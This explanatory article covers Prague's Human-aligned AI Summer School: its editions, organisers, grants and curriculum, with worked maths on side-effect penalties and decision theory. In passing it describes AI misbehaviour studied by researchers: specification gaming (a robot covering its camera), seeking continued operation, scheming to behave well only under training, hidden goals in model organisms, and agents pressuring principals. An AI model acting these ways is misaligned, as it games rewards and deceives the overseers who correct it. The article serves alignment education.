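# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague: what it teaches and what a short lecture course can achieve

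## What is the Human-aligned AI Summer School, and who runs it?

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a four-day course on AI alignment in Prague. It first ran in August 2018, and the sixth edition followed in July 2026. The organisers aim it at PhD students, machine-learning researchers inside and outside universities, and strong students who have not yet started research. Participants attend lectures, expert panels, and smaller workshops and discussions, and have time to talk over project ideas with the speakers and each other. Most of the content is technical. The organisers favour approaches and frameworks over the newest results, which makes the event closer to a short course than to a research conference. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's summary of the first edition, estimates that there were about 15 hours of talks, or a little under four hours a day.

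AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. *AISN #14*, a newsletter issue on AI safety, reported that OpenAI used the word in 2023 to mean making sure that AI systems act according to human intent. Engineers train these systems on something they can measure, such as a score or a rater's approval, rather than writing a goal into the code, and the measure can differ from what they wanted. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt can earn them by covering the camera instead of cleaning the floor. Researchers call this specification gaming. They also worry about instrumental goals, such as money, information or continued operation, which help with almost any final goal and which a system might therefore seek without anyone having asked it to. "What people intend" is also unclear, because people want different things. *AISN #14*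 made this point about OpenAI's definition and added that safety would have to involve compromise between different human intents.

Agent foundations, the theoretical end of the field, studies what an agent is and how it should reason and decide. The usual starting point is the expected-utility agent, an idealised agent that weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. No real agent works like this, because people and AI systems have limited time and information, are part of the world they reason about, and may consist of parts with different goals. Researchers look for mathematics that still holds under these conditions. *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* advertises a research programme with one track for building formal models of agents and of how values form, and another for implementing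 and testing such models. This work bears fairly directly on alignment, because anyone who wants to show that an AI system will keep pursuing a given goal first needs to define what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

### The six editions

The first school ran from 2 to 5 August 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that its researcher Daniel Filan spoke there to about 30 students and took part in a panel discussion. This is the only known head count for any edition, and it covers only one speaker's audience, so total attendance may have been somewhat higher.

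There is very little record of the second edition. A week-long workshop on group rationality took place in the countryside near Prague from 28 July to 3 August 2019. Its organisers told prospective applicants in *Epistea Summer Experiment* (2019) that it would not clash with the Human-Aligned AI event and that they could attend both. This is good evidence that someone had planned a school for about the same time, but it doesn't establish the school's dates or size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a payout report of the grant-making Long-Term Future Fund, listed a grant for the "third" school in summer 2022, so there must have been a second one before it.

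Sources disagree about how long that third school lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 226*, a notice on a widely read blog, advertised a three-day programme, but this was presumably a mistake. The grant was for four days, and *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from an organisation that promotes AI research and business in Prague, described a four-day event from 4 to 7 August.

After another year without a school, the event settled into an annual rhythm, with editions in July 2024, July 2025 and July 2026.

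| Edition | Dates | Organising body or organisers | Size | Source for organiser or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2018 | 2–5 August | Czech Association for Effective Altruism | About 30 in one speaker's audience (actual) | CHAI for size |
| 2nd, 2019 | Not known; planned to avoid 28 July–3 August | Not known | Not known | *Epistea Summer Experiment*, for the event's existence only |
| 3rd, 2022 | 4–7 August | Tomáš Gavenčiak, as grant recipient | 150 (planned) | Bergal and colleagues |
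| 4th, 2024 | 17–20 July | Epistea, as grant recipient | 130 (planned) | Aggregated grant records |
| 5th, 2025 | 22–25 July | Epistea, as grant recipient | 120 (planned) | Aggregated grant records |
| 6th, 2026 | 13–16 July | Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Kovarik and Kulveit, who announced it | Not known | Gajdova for organisers |

The figures in the size column are not directly comparable, because the 2018 figure counts people who attended and the later ones come from funding applications, where the organisers said how many participants they hoped to have. The column therefore doesn't show that the school grew from 30 to 150 and then slowly shrank. Plans and attendance may have differed, since in late June 2025, about four weeks before the fifth school opened, the organisers still had places and were asking readers to help them find suitable people. They may well have filled those places in July.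 For 2026 they expected most spots to go by the middle of June.

From 2022 onwards, the organisers seem to have planned for a much larger group than the one Filan addressed. A lecturer can take questions from 30 people and learn who most of them are by the end of the week. That is no longer possible in plenary sessions with 120 or 150 people, so more of this contact has to happen in the smaller workshops.

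### The organisers

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism ran the school at first. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the largest risks of the century. Epistea, a Prague non-profit association that did not yet exist when the first school was held, later took over.

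According to Epistea, Jan Kulveit and a small group of collaborators founded it in 2019 to do research and education in rationality and epistemics, the study of how people form accurate beliefs. It later relaunched with a broader role, supporting projects in "existential security" (protection against catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple civilisation), epistemics, rationality and effective altruism. It runs some projects itself, including a residency programme. It provides others with staff, operations, know-how or fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. Epistea lists the school, abbreviated HAAISS, among the projects it supports, along with PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) and the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles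 University.

The people running the school have changed less than the organisations. Kulveit was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and now leads ACS, according to a biography from PAIR. PAIR is a summer programme on AI and reasoning for teenagers and young adults, which Kulveit directed in 2023 and 2024. Gavenčiak, who received the grant for the 2022 school, and Kulveit were the core of ACS when it started. Vojta Kovarik works at the Czech Technical University in Prague and spoke at the 2025 school. Anna Gajdova announced the sixth school with the other three on 20 May 2026. The year before, Gajdova publicised PAIR and, with Kulveit, an experimental workshop on collective cognition.

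A small circle in Prague runs the school alongside several other courses and camps, and some of its members also do alignment research. People from outside the circle do most of the teaching. Of the ten speakers the organisers confirmed for 2025, only Kulveit and Kovarik were among the four people who later announced the next edition. Others came from the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind, KU Leuven and the University of Texas at Austin, and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic spoke remotely.

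### The research group behind some of the organisers

ACS is four years younger than the school. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and their colleagues announced it in 2022 as an academic group at the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University with physicists, evolutionary biologists, anthropologists and philosophers. A non-profit also supported the group, which let it hire more flexibly and pay competitive salaries. Epistea plays that kind of role. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, recorded Epistea as the charity that receives the fund's general support for ACS. Students could also take a master's degree or a doctorate under the group's supervision.

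The founders began from what they called an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between an AI system and the company that builds it, between that company and its government, and between the government and its citizens. Most alignment research deals with a single interface and ignores the rest of the world. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI system with its creators and assume that it will then help them sort out politics.

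The ACS founders doubted that the problems separate so neatly. Suppose a company builds a narrow AI system that is excellent at modelling and persuading people, and the system does exactly what the company wants. The interface between company and machine works well, but the system could still change who wins elections, and the winners could then change what the company may build. The founders built a research programme on the possibility that such interfaces interact strongly, though they did not claim to have shown that they always do. Other alignment researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputed the programme from the start.

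They gave several examples of what they would work on, including hierarchical agency, in which a whole and its parts can both usefully be described as agents, as with a firm and its employees. Game theory has plenty of mathematics for agents at the same level, such as two rival firms. The founders wanted something comparable for the relation between a firm and the people in it.

Another was alignment with a principal (whoever the AI system is supposed to serve) that has conflicting wishes. The founders sketched a toy model. A system H, such as a person, has parts p₁, p₂, and so on, each with its own utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. The parts share a picture of the world. A mechanism Σ, such as a vote, combines their wishes into a decision. An alignment procedure f takes H as input and, if it works, produces an aligned agent A = f(H).

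The difficulty is that f has several reasonable definitions. Imagine a person with three parts, two of which want to watch television tonight while the third wants to study for an exam. If A follows the majority vote, it turns on the television. If A gives every part some weight, it proposes an hour of study and then a film. If A does what the person would approve of after calm reflection, it may stop them from watching television. All three are ways of being aligned with the same person, but they lead to quite different results. Many proposals in the field use one of these definitions with no mention of the others.

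A principal with conflicting wishes is hard to serve, so under some definitions of alignment, an AI system does better if the principal becomes more consistent. This gives the system an incentive to push the principal in that direction. The founders considered this potentially dangerous even where the alignment procedure seems to have worked.

The remaining example drew on Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler. In this example, the world contains many AI systems of varying power and specialisation, none strong enough to take over. Protecting people then depends partly on how the systems check and balance one another, not only on the goals of any single system.

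The school had already run twice when the group appeared, so it should not be treated as the teaching arm of this programme. But the two were close in 2022. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated event listing that matches the 2022 edition, gave the Center for Theoretical Study as the location. It also encouraged applications from people in evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics who wanted to apply their knowledge to alignment. Two of those three fields were already represented at the centre.

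### What the school costs

The Long-Term Future Fund has paid for at least part of three editions. The fund is part of EA Funds, a grant-making body of the effective altruism movement, and supports work that its managers expect to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In the fund's own report, Bergal and colleagues recorded a grant of $110,000 to Gavenčiak in March 2022 for a four-day school with 150 participants. The amounts for the next two schools come from an aggregator of grant records, which is weaker evidence. It lists two grants to Epistea, $160,000 for 2024, with 130 planned participants, and $115,000 for 2025, with 120.

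The grants came to about $730 per planned participant in 2022, $1,230 in 2024 and $960 in 2025. This is roughly $180, $310 and $240 per person per day of the school.

The grants may not have covered the full cost of the school. Participants' fees, other donors, a discounted university venue or Epistea's staff time could have covered the rest, which would make the true cost per person higher than these figures. The figures would also be higher if fewer people came than planned. With 100 participants instead of 150, for example, the 2022 grant would have been $1,100 each. They would be lower if some of the money went unspent or more people came than planned. The fund paid roughly a thousand dollars per participant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the school became less efficient between 2022 and 2024, particularly as the organisers may have asked for a larger share of the budget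 the second time.

The fund's 2022 grant to the school was roughly three times its average grant. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and its managers estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. They still supported the school twice more, which suggests that they continued to think well of it but is not evidence of what participants gained. The payout report explains the reasoning behind some grants at length but includes the school only as a single line in a table.

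The fund received about 45% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, so its judgement was not wholly independent either. Bergal and colleagues described efforts to become more independent of the foundation. A change of mind at Open Philanthropy could therefore have affected the school, even though it did not fund the school directly.

### Who gets in

In recent years the organisers have reviewed applications as they arrive and urged people to apply early. The 2022 school had a deadline, listed on Astral Codex Ten as 19 June, about six and a half weeks before the school began. The call for the 2026 school came out less than eight weeks before it opened, which is short notice for anyone who needs a visa or has to arrange leave.

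The school expects participants to already understand current machine learning methods and some of the theory behind them. The listing from Privacy Salon named deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also recommended a basic grasp of the alignment problem, including specification gaming, instrumental goals and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Biologists and economists were welcome that year, but the same technical expectations applied to them.

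By 2025 the organisers were also trying to reach newcomers to alignment, and said they were particularly interested in technical students and researchers with a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. This matters when judging the school by what its participants do later. A doctoral student who can already train neural networks and has been reading about AI risk for a year may well end up in the field without four days in Prague. The school could plausibly make more of a difference to a mathematician who has barely heard of the problem, or no difference if the mathematician carries on as before.

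The 2025 organisers had money to support some participants, and in late June they still had some of it left, as well as open places. The 2022 school took on students and other volunteers. *prg.ai newsletter #25* advertised for reliable helpers who could communicate in English, prepare the venues and assist with logistics.

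## What has the school taught, and how much of it is theory?

The recorded lectures of the first school, in 2018, were mostly about mathematical models of goals and decisions. By 2024, half of the announced topics were about the training, testing and inner workings of existing AI systems, and theory was one of several subjects. The evidence for this change is uneven, with one attendee's notes for 2018, the organisers' announcements for 2024 to 2026, and very little for the two schools in between.

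### The lectures of 2018

The attendee's summary of the first school covers four lecturers. Daniel Filan taught value learning, which means using people's behavior to work out what they want, and also lectured on how people plan. Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations. Daniel Braun presented a theory of bounded rationality, or decision-making under limits on information and computation. Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind covered side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes while pursuing its goal.

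Filan's material on planning began with the way people plan in layers. Someone travelling to another city thinks about packing, getting to the station and catching the train, and leaves the steps and turns for later. Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets an AI system plan in layers too. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the agent picks an action in each state of the world, and that action determines the probability of each next state. Planning one small action at a time becomes very slow when a task takes thousands of them. An "option" bundles many actions into a single choice, such as "go to the station", with one rule for how to act while it runs and another for when it ends.

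Options fit into the existing mathematics. The value of a state is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there, and the Bellman equation calculates it from the values of the states that come next. For an option o that runs for k steps, the equation becomes:

V(s) = maxₒ E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards the agent collects while the option runs, s′ is the state where the option ends, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An ordinary action is the case where k = 1, so the usual methods for solving these problems still work, and the agent can plan in larger steps. In 2018 the leading systems either learned their hierarchy from experience across many tasks or used a neural network with two modules.

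Filan's list of what he taught, published by CHAI, matches the attendee's notes on inverse reinforcement learning, its cooperative version and hierarchical reinforcement learning. It also includes an online textbook on writing models of agents as computer programs, which the attendee did not mention. The notes therefore seem reliable on what they cover but incomplete, and the attendee apologised for leaving some talks out.

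### Side effects: one lecture in detail

Krakovna's subject, side effects, illustrates the level of the teaching. Suppose engineers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the quickest route may go through it. The engineers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but then they would also need to think of everything else in the room. Researchers on side effects look for a general penalty that discourages needless disruption, so that engineers don't have to list every object.

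A good penalty should apply only to changes that the task does not require. It should also distinguish what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway, and treat irreversible changes as worse than reversible ones. These requirements are hard to meet. For example, an AI system that cured cancer would also raise life expectancy, and nobody would want the system to prevent that, even though it is an enormous change to the world.

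Most proposals have the same form. At each moment t, the agent's score is:

score = r − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ is the actual state of the world, and s′ₜ is the baseline state to compare it with. The measure d gives the distance between the two states, and β sets how much that distance matters. A designer has to choose the baseline and the measure.

The starting state is an obvious but poor baseline. If someone in the room eats their lunch, the world no longer matches its starting state, so the agent has a reason to stop them. The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing, avoids this problem. The person would have eaten their lunch anyway, so the agent is not penalized for it.

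But the inaction baseline creates a strange incentive of its own, because an agent can do best by saving an object and then breaking it. In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end and break. The agent earns 10 points for lifting it off, then loses 1 point for every minute the vase stays whole, because without the agent it would have broken. If 20 minutes remain, an agent that does nothing scores 0, one that saves the vase and leaves it alone scores −10, and one that saves it and smashes it two minutes later scores 8.

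Krakovna's answer was relative reachability. Instead of penalising every difference from the baseline, it penalises the agent only for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s))

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages the losses in reachability over all |S| possible states, counting gains as zero.

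In a simple example with four states, the robot is on the left or the right, and the vase is whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states, because it can cross the room and smash the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the two states with a broken vase. If the robot breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, two of the four states become unreachable, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it saves a vase that would have broken, no state becomes harder to reach and the penalty is 0, so the robot gains nothing by smashing the vase afterwards. According to the attendee, the method led to safe behaviour in small simulated grid worlds, one with a conveyor belt and one resembling the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

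The repair is less complete if R also depends on how long it takes to reach a state. Smashing a vase takes a moment, so states with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach from a world where the vase is whole. This leaves a small penalty for keeping the vase whole, and so a small reason to smash it. A stepwise baseline deals with this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so smashing it counts as damage.

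The Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published workshop slides on this version of the method. According to the slides, it had all the desired properties but could take too much computation to be practical. A room with 100 positions for the robot and 20 vases, each whole or broken, has about 105 million states, so a full table of how easily the robot can get from each state to every other would have about 11 quadrillion entries.

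The formula also weights all states equally, so it does not distinguish a family heirloom from a cheap glass. Shun Zhang and colleagues tried a different approach the same summer. As Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), a digest of new alignment research, they divided the features of an environment into those the agent may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. Once every feature has a label, ordinary planning methods are enough. But labelling them all would be very tedious for a human operator, so the agent has to choose what to ask about. This method uses human judgement about what matters but takes up human time, while relative reachability needs no labels.

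Krakovna's approach also left open what "doing nothing" means. The meaning is clear enough for a robot standing in a room, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash, and almost any action looks good compared with a crash. It was also unclear how well the method would work for a very capable system in the real world. The organisers did not include side effects among the topics they announced for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

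### The gap in the record

The topics and speakers of the 2019 school are unknown. For 2022 there are general descriptions but no list of talks or lecturers. *prg.ai newsletter #25* invited people to discuss the latest trends in alignment research, but described the main focus as approaches and "more advanced frameworks". Privacy Salon's listing included interpretability in the recommended background knowledge, so the teaching that year probably wasn't all abstract theory. This is weak evidence, since lecturers don't always use what they ask participants to know.

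### The programmes from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 organisers announced six topics, beginning with an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it. Another topic was the alignment of large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. It included reinforcement learning from human feedback and a newer method, direct preference optimisation. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The organisers also wanted to cover the shortcomings of these methods.

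One topic covered evaluations, which measure how AI systems behave, and another covered interpretability and the science of deep learning. Alignment theory was a separate topic. The organisers contrasted it with "prosaic" alignment (work on current systems) and said theory aims for deeper understanding that generalises better. The last topic was alignment in complex systems, where many people and AI systems interact.

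In 2025 the organisers grouped the material into three areas:

- Technical alignment research covered evaluations, interpretability, scalable oversight (how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check) and model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.
- AI strategy covered how soon powerful AI might arrive, how to govern it, economic models of its development, and gradual disempowerment, the risk that people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their roles.
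- Foundational frameworks covered cooperation among many agents, theories of agency, bounded rationality and realistic models of goal-directed behaviour.

Besides Kulveit, Kovarik and Hubinger, the confirmed speakers were Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, Lewis Hammond of Oxford and the Cooperative AI Foundation, Gavin Leech of the University of Cambridge and the research firm Arb, Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas at Austin, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, Torben Swoboda of KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School, and Standa Fort, who had left Anthropic and DeepMind for a startup still operating in secret. The organisers announced the speakers without saying who would teach what.

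The 2026 programme opened with the classical arguments for AI risk, and the organisers planned to examine how well a decade of evidence supported each. One is that capabilities might increase suddenly and leave no time to fix problems. Another is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. A third is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later.

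They also planned to teach what the leading companies do in post-training, the work on a model after its initial training on huge amounts of text. This included character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, determines the reward. Another topic, understanding AI systems, ranged from the mechanisms inside networks to the "psychology" of language models. Complex systems also returned as a topic.

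Representational alignment was a new topic. It concerns whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that the internal representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve. If AI systems share our concepts, it should be easier to specify goals for them in human terms. They would still need to adopt those goals, because a system can understand a concept such as honesty without acting on it.

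The organisers were still confirming speakers when they announced the 2026 school in May, and it is unclear who taught in July.

### Is "theory-heavy" a fair label?

How much of the teaching is theory depends on what counts as theory. The strict count below includes topics that are mainly about what agents are or how they reason and decide, and topics the organisers presented as theory or foundations. The generous count adds any topic in which formal models or conceptual arguments play a large part.

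| Edition | Topics | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Value learning; agent foundations; bounded rationality; hierarchical planning; side effects | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2019 | Unknown | – | – |
| 2022 | Unknown | – | – |
| 2024 | Overview; language-model alignment; evaluations; interpretability; alignment theory; complex systems | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 2025 | Technical research; strategy; foundational frameworks | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
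| 2026 | Classical arguments; post-training; understanding AI systems; representational alignment; complex systems | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The label fits the 2018 school on both the strict and the looser count. It does not fit the later schools on the strict count, although conceptual argument still took up a good part of their programmes. Both counts rise from 2024 to 2025 and fall in 2026, so neither declines steadily after the initial drop.

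These numbers are rough. A topic might have taken one hour or six, and the count leaves out workshops and panels. The 2018 topics come from talks that one person remembered, while the later ones are headings that organisers wrote before the event. There are so few headings that one doubtful case can change the result a lot. Moving representational alignment out of the generous count, for example, would cut the 2026 figure from 60% to 40%. The 2025 result is a little more reliable, because four of the twelve subjects named within the three areas belong to foundational frameworks, which is again one third. The organisers keep an archive of recordings from earlier years, and adding up the length of each talk could give a much better estimate.

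### Why teach frameworks instead of the latest results?

From 2022 onwards, the organisers described their preference for frameworks in almost the same words each time. A framework in this sense need not be theoretical. Reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as one, and a lecturer can explain how it works and where it fails without reporting the newest benchmark scores.

The main argument for the policy is that frameworks stay useful longer than the latest results. A month before the first school, the lead item in Shah's newsletter was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateur players at the video game Dota 2. A school devoted to the latest results would have covered such systems, and much of the detail would have been of little use to someone working on language models a few years later.

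The same newsletter issue included Jon Gauthier's related argument that research on the safety of systems built with roughly today's methods may become useless if the methods change. He compared such research to efforts to remove horse manure, a serious public health hazard in late nineteenth-century cities. Planners could have put great effort into removing it, but cars replaced the horses and brought pollution and traffic accidents instead.

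One idea from 2018 has lasted well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Filan taught, means inferring from behaviour the reward that would best explain it. Researchers often assume for this purpose that people are Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. Engineers commonly make the same assumption when they learn from human comparisons of a language model's answers. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

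P(A preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the rater picks the better one about 73% of the time. Engineers infer the rewards from many such choices. A participant who understood this in 2018 would have recognised a central part of language-model training when it became important.

But frameworks can go out of date too, because they rest on assumptions about future AI systems that can be wrong. Some theorists argued that an AI system that improves itself must be able to prove that each change is good, because a small error could alter its goals. Shah replied that this treats the system as an optimiser of an explicit utility function, and doubted that powerful systems would look like one. A mistake would then be more likely to make the system worse at its job than to give it a dangerous new goal. For example, a version of OpenAI Five with a serious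 bug still learned to beat people.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant made another argument for theory, one that doesn't depend on how long the theory lasts. He pointed out that strong optimisation makes very unlikely outcomes likely. A single draw from a bell curve has about one chance in 32,000 of landing more than four standard deviations above the average, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly be that extreme. An AI system that searches through a vast number of plans may likewise find the rare plan that defeats a safety measure, even if the measure works on nearly all the others. Ordinary testing could easily miss that plan, so Garrabrant thought the field needed a mathematician's kind of understanding. Shah found this convincing for a system vastly smarter than people but was less sure about the systems before it, since people keep one another in check fairly well without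 a deep theory of how humans work.

The strongest reason to worry about the policy is that participants may learn ideas that no current system can test. A student who misunderstands a training method finds out when the code fails, but can hold a mistaken view about idealised agents for years. The theory may also take too long to develop. Shah accepted that Gauthier might be right but still worked on methods close to those then in use, partly because that work would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon. Shah also expected that reaching the level of rigour some theorists wanted would take more time than was available.

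This objection was more serious in 2018 than it is now. Researchers could then try out relative reachability in a grid world, but they had few systems on which to test an idea like scheming. With model organisms, which the 2025 school covered, they can train a model to hide a goal and check whether standard safety training removes it. The 2026 organisers' plan to compare the classical arguments with the evidence also partly answers the objection. The objection still applies to questions that nobody can test in advance, such as how to align a whole civilisation once AI systems are as capable as people, which was also on the 2026 programme.

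## What did the lectures on agency teach?

In two lectures in 2018, Abram Demski questioned different assumptions behind the expected-utility agent. The first lecture was about whether such an agent's beliefs and values are separate. The second was about what changes when the agent is part of the world it is trying to influence.

### The expected-utility agent

For each action a, an expected-utility agent calculates:

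EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

P(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s of the world, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a wet walk is worth −10, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, which is less than 6, so the agent takes the umbrella.

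The theory applies even if the agent never does this arithmetic. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. They must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if they prefer C to B and B to A, they must prefer C to A (transitivity). A small enough chance of a terrible outcome must not reverse a preference (continuity), and whatever two lotteries have in common must not affect the choice between them (independence).

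The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money without limit. Someone who will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A ends up with A and a dollar less. Independence is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses Allais' paradox to illustrate the problem. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both choices.

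### Savage and Jeffrey-Bolker

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds. In most decisions the agent has to supply the probabilities itself. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory handles this by separating states from outcomes. States are the things the agent is uncertain about and can't control, outcomes are the things it cares about, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences among acts meet Savage's axioms, only one set of probabilities fits them, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

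This result requires the agent to have preferences about every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as an act that leads to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Savage's approach also works properly only if acts don't affect the probabilities of states. For example, a smoker who is thinking of quitting can't treat "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely.

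Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s that puts everything in one category. "It rains", "I live to 80" and "I quit smoking" are all events, and every event has both a probability P and a value V. The value of an event E is the average value of the different ways it could happen, weighted by how likely each is if E happens:

V(E) = Σᵢ V(Eᵢ) · P(Eᵢ | E)

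If quitting gives the smoker a 70% chance of a long life worth 10 and a 30% chance of a short one worth 2, quitting is worth 7.6. The agent compares the events it can bring about and picks the one with the highest value.

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory suits an agent that has to think about itself. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing this theory with Savage's, argues that such an agent needs to be able to represent its own choices and shouldn't have to rank things it considers impossible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I will pick up the pen" is an event like any other, and the agent can leave impossible events out of its ranking.

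### Why preferences don't fix beliefs

The disadvantage of the Jeffrey-Bolker theory was the subject of Demski's first lecture, which drew on one of Demski's own blog posts. Even when preferences meet all of Bolker's axioms, they don't determine P and V. Anyone who has one pair that fits can produce others:

P′ = P(cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

Here a, b, c and d are fixed numbers. ad − bc must be positive to preserve the ranking of events. cV + d must be positive for every possible event to avoid negative probabilities, and must equal 1 for the event certain to happen so that total probability stays at 1.

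The new pair works because P and the product PV both add up across events that can't happen together. P′ equals cPV + dP and P′V′ equals aPV + bP, so they add up in the same way, and V′ is still a proper average.

Take an event A that is as likely as not, with a value of 1 if it happens and −1 if it doesn't. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 gives:

| Event | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
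| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Not-A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| A or not-A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first description, the agent has no idea whether A will happen and cares equally about both possibilities. On the second, it is fairly confident of A but dreads the alternative. Both descriptions give the same ranking, so the agent makes the same choices under either. Similarly, a person who pays a lot for flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but be terrified of it.

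The difference goes beyond units. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce, 2000) gives a narrower form of Bolker's result, with a = 1 + c, b = 0 and d = 1, which keeps the zero and the unit of value fixed. With c = 0.5, the value of A stays at 1 but the value of not-A falls from −1 to −3. With c = −0.5, not-A becomes the likelier event, so two descriptions of the same agent can differ even on which of two events is more probable.

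The change can also make an agent's actions look like evidence about things they don't affect. In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork in the road could be in either of two worlds. In one, the left path leads to a rich city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The traveller gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25. After the transformation in the table, the probability of the rich-city world is 2/3 if the traveller goes left and 2/7 if they go right. Going left is still better, with a value of 0.22 against −0.29 for going right. The correlation between path and world confused several people in the audience.

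Watching an agent learn by Bayes' rule, as well as choose, doesn't show which description of it is right. When the agent learns that E is true, it replaces P(X) with P(X and E)/P(E). The probabilities in both descriptions can change this way, and after any piece of evidence the two descriptions still rank the remaining events in the same order.

The attendee who summarised the lecture understood this as a challenge to designs for AI systems that use Bayesian updating. The challenge seems limited, since engineers who write P and V into a system separately know which pair they wrote. It is more serious for anyone inferring an agent's values from its behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who assumes that the agent in the table thinks A and not-A equally likely will conclude that it cares equally about both, while one who assumes that it gives A a 75% chance will conclude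 that not-A is three times as bad as A is good.

### Ways to settle the question

One reply is to allow values with no upper or lower limit. If c is positive, a sufficiently bad event then makes cV + d negative, and if c is negative, a sufficiently good one does. That leaves only c = 0, which doesn't change the probabilities. But unlimited values also allow gambles with infinite expected value, such as a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. The agent would give up any finite good to play such a gamble. Joyce considered this kind of problem a compelling reason to keep preferences bounded, but bounding them brings the ambiguity back.

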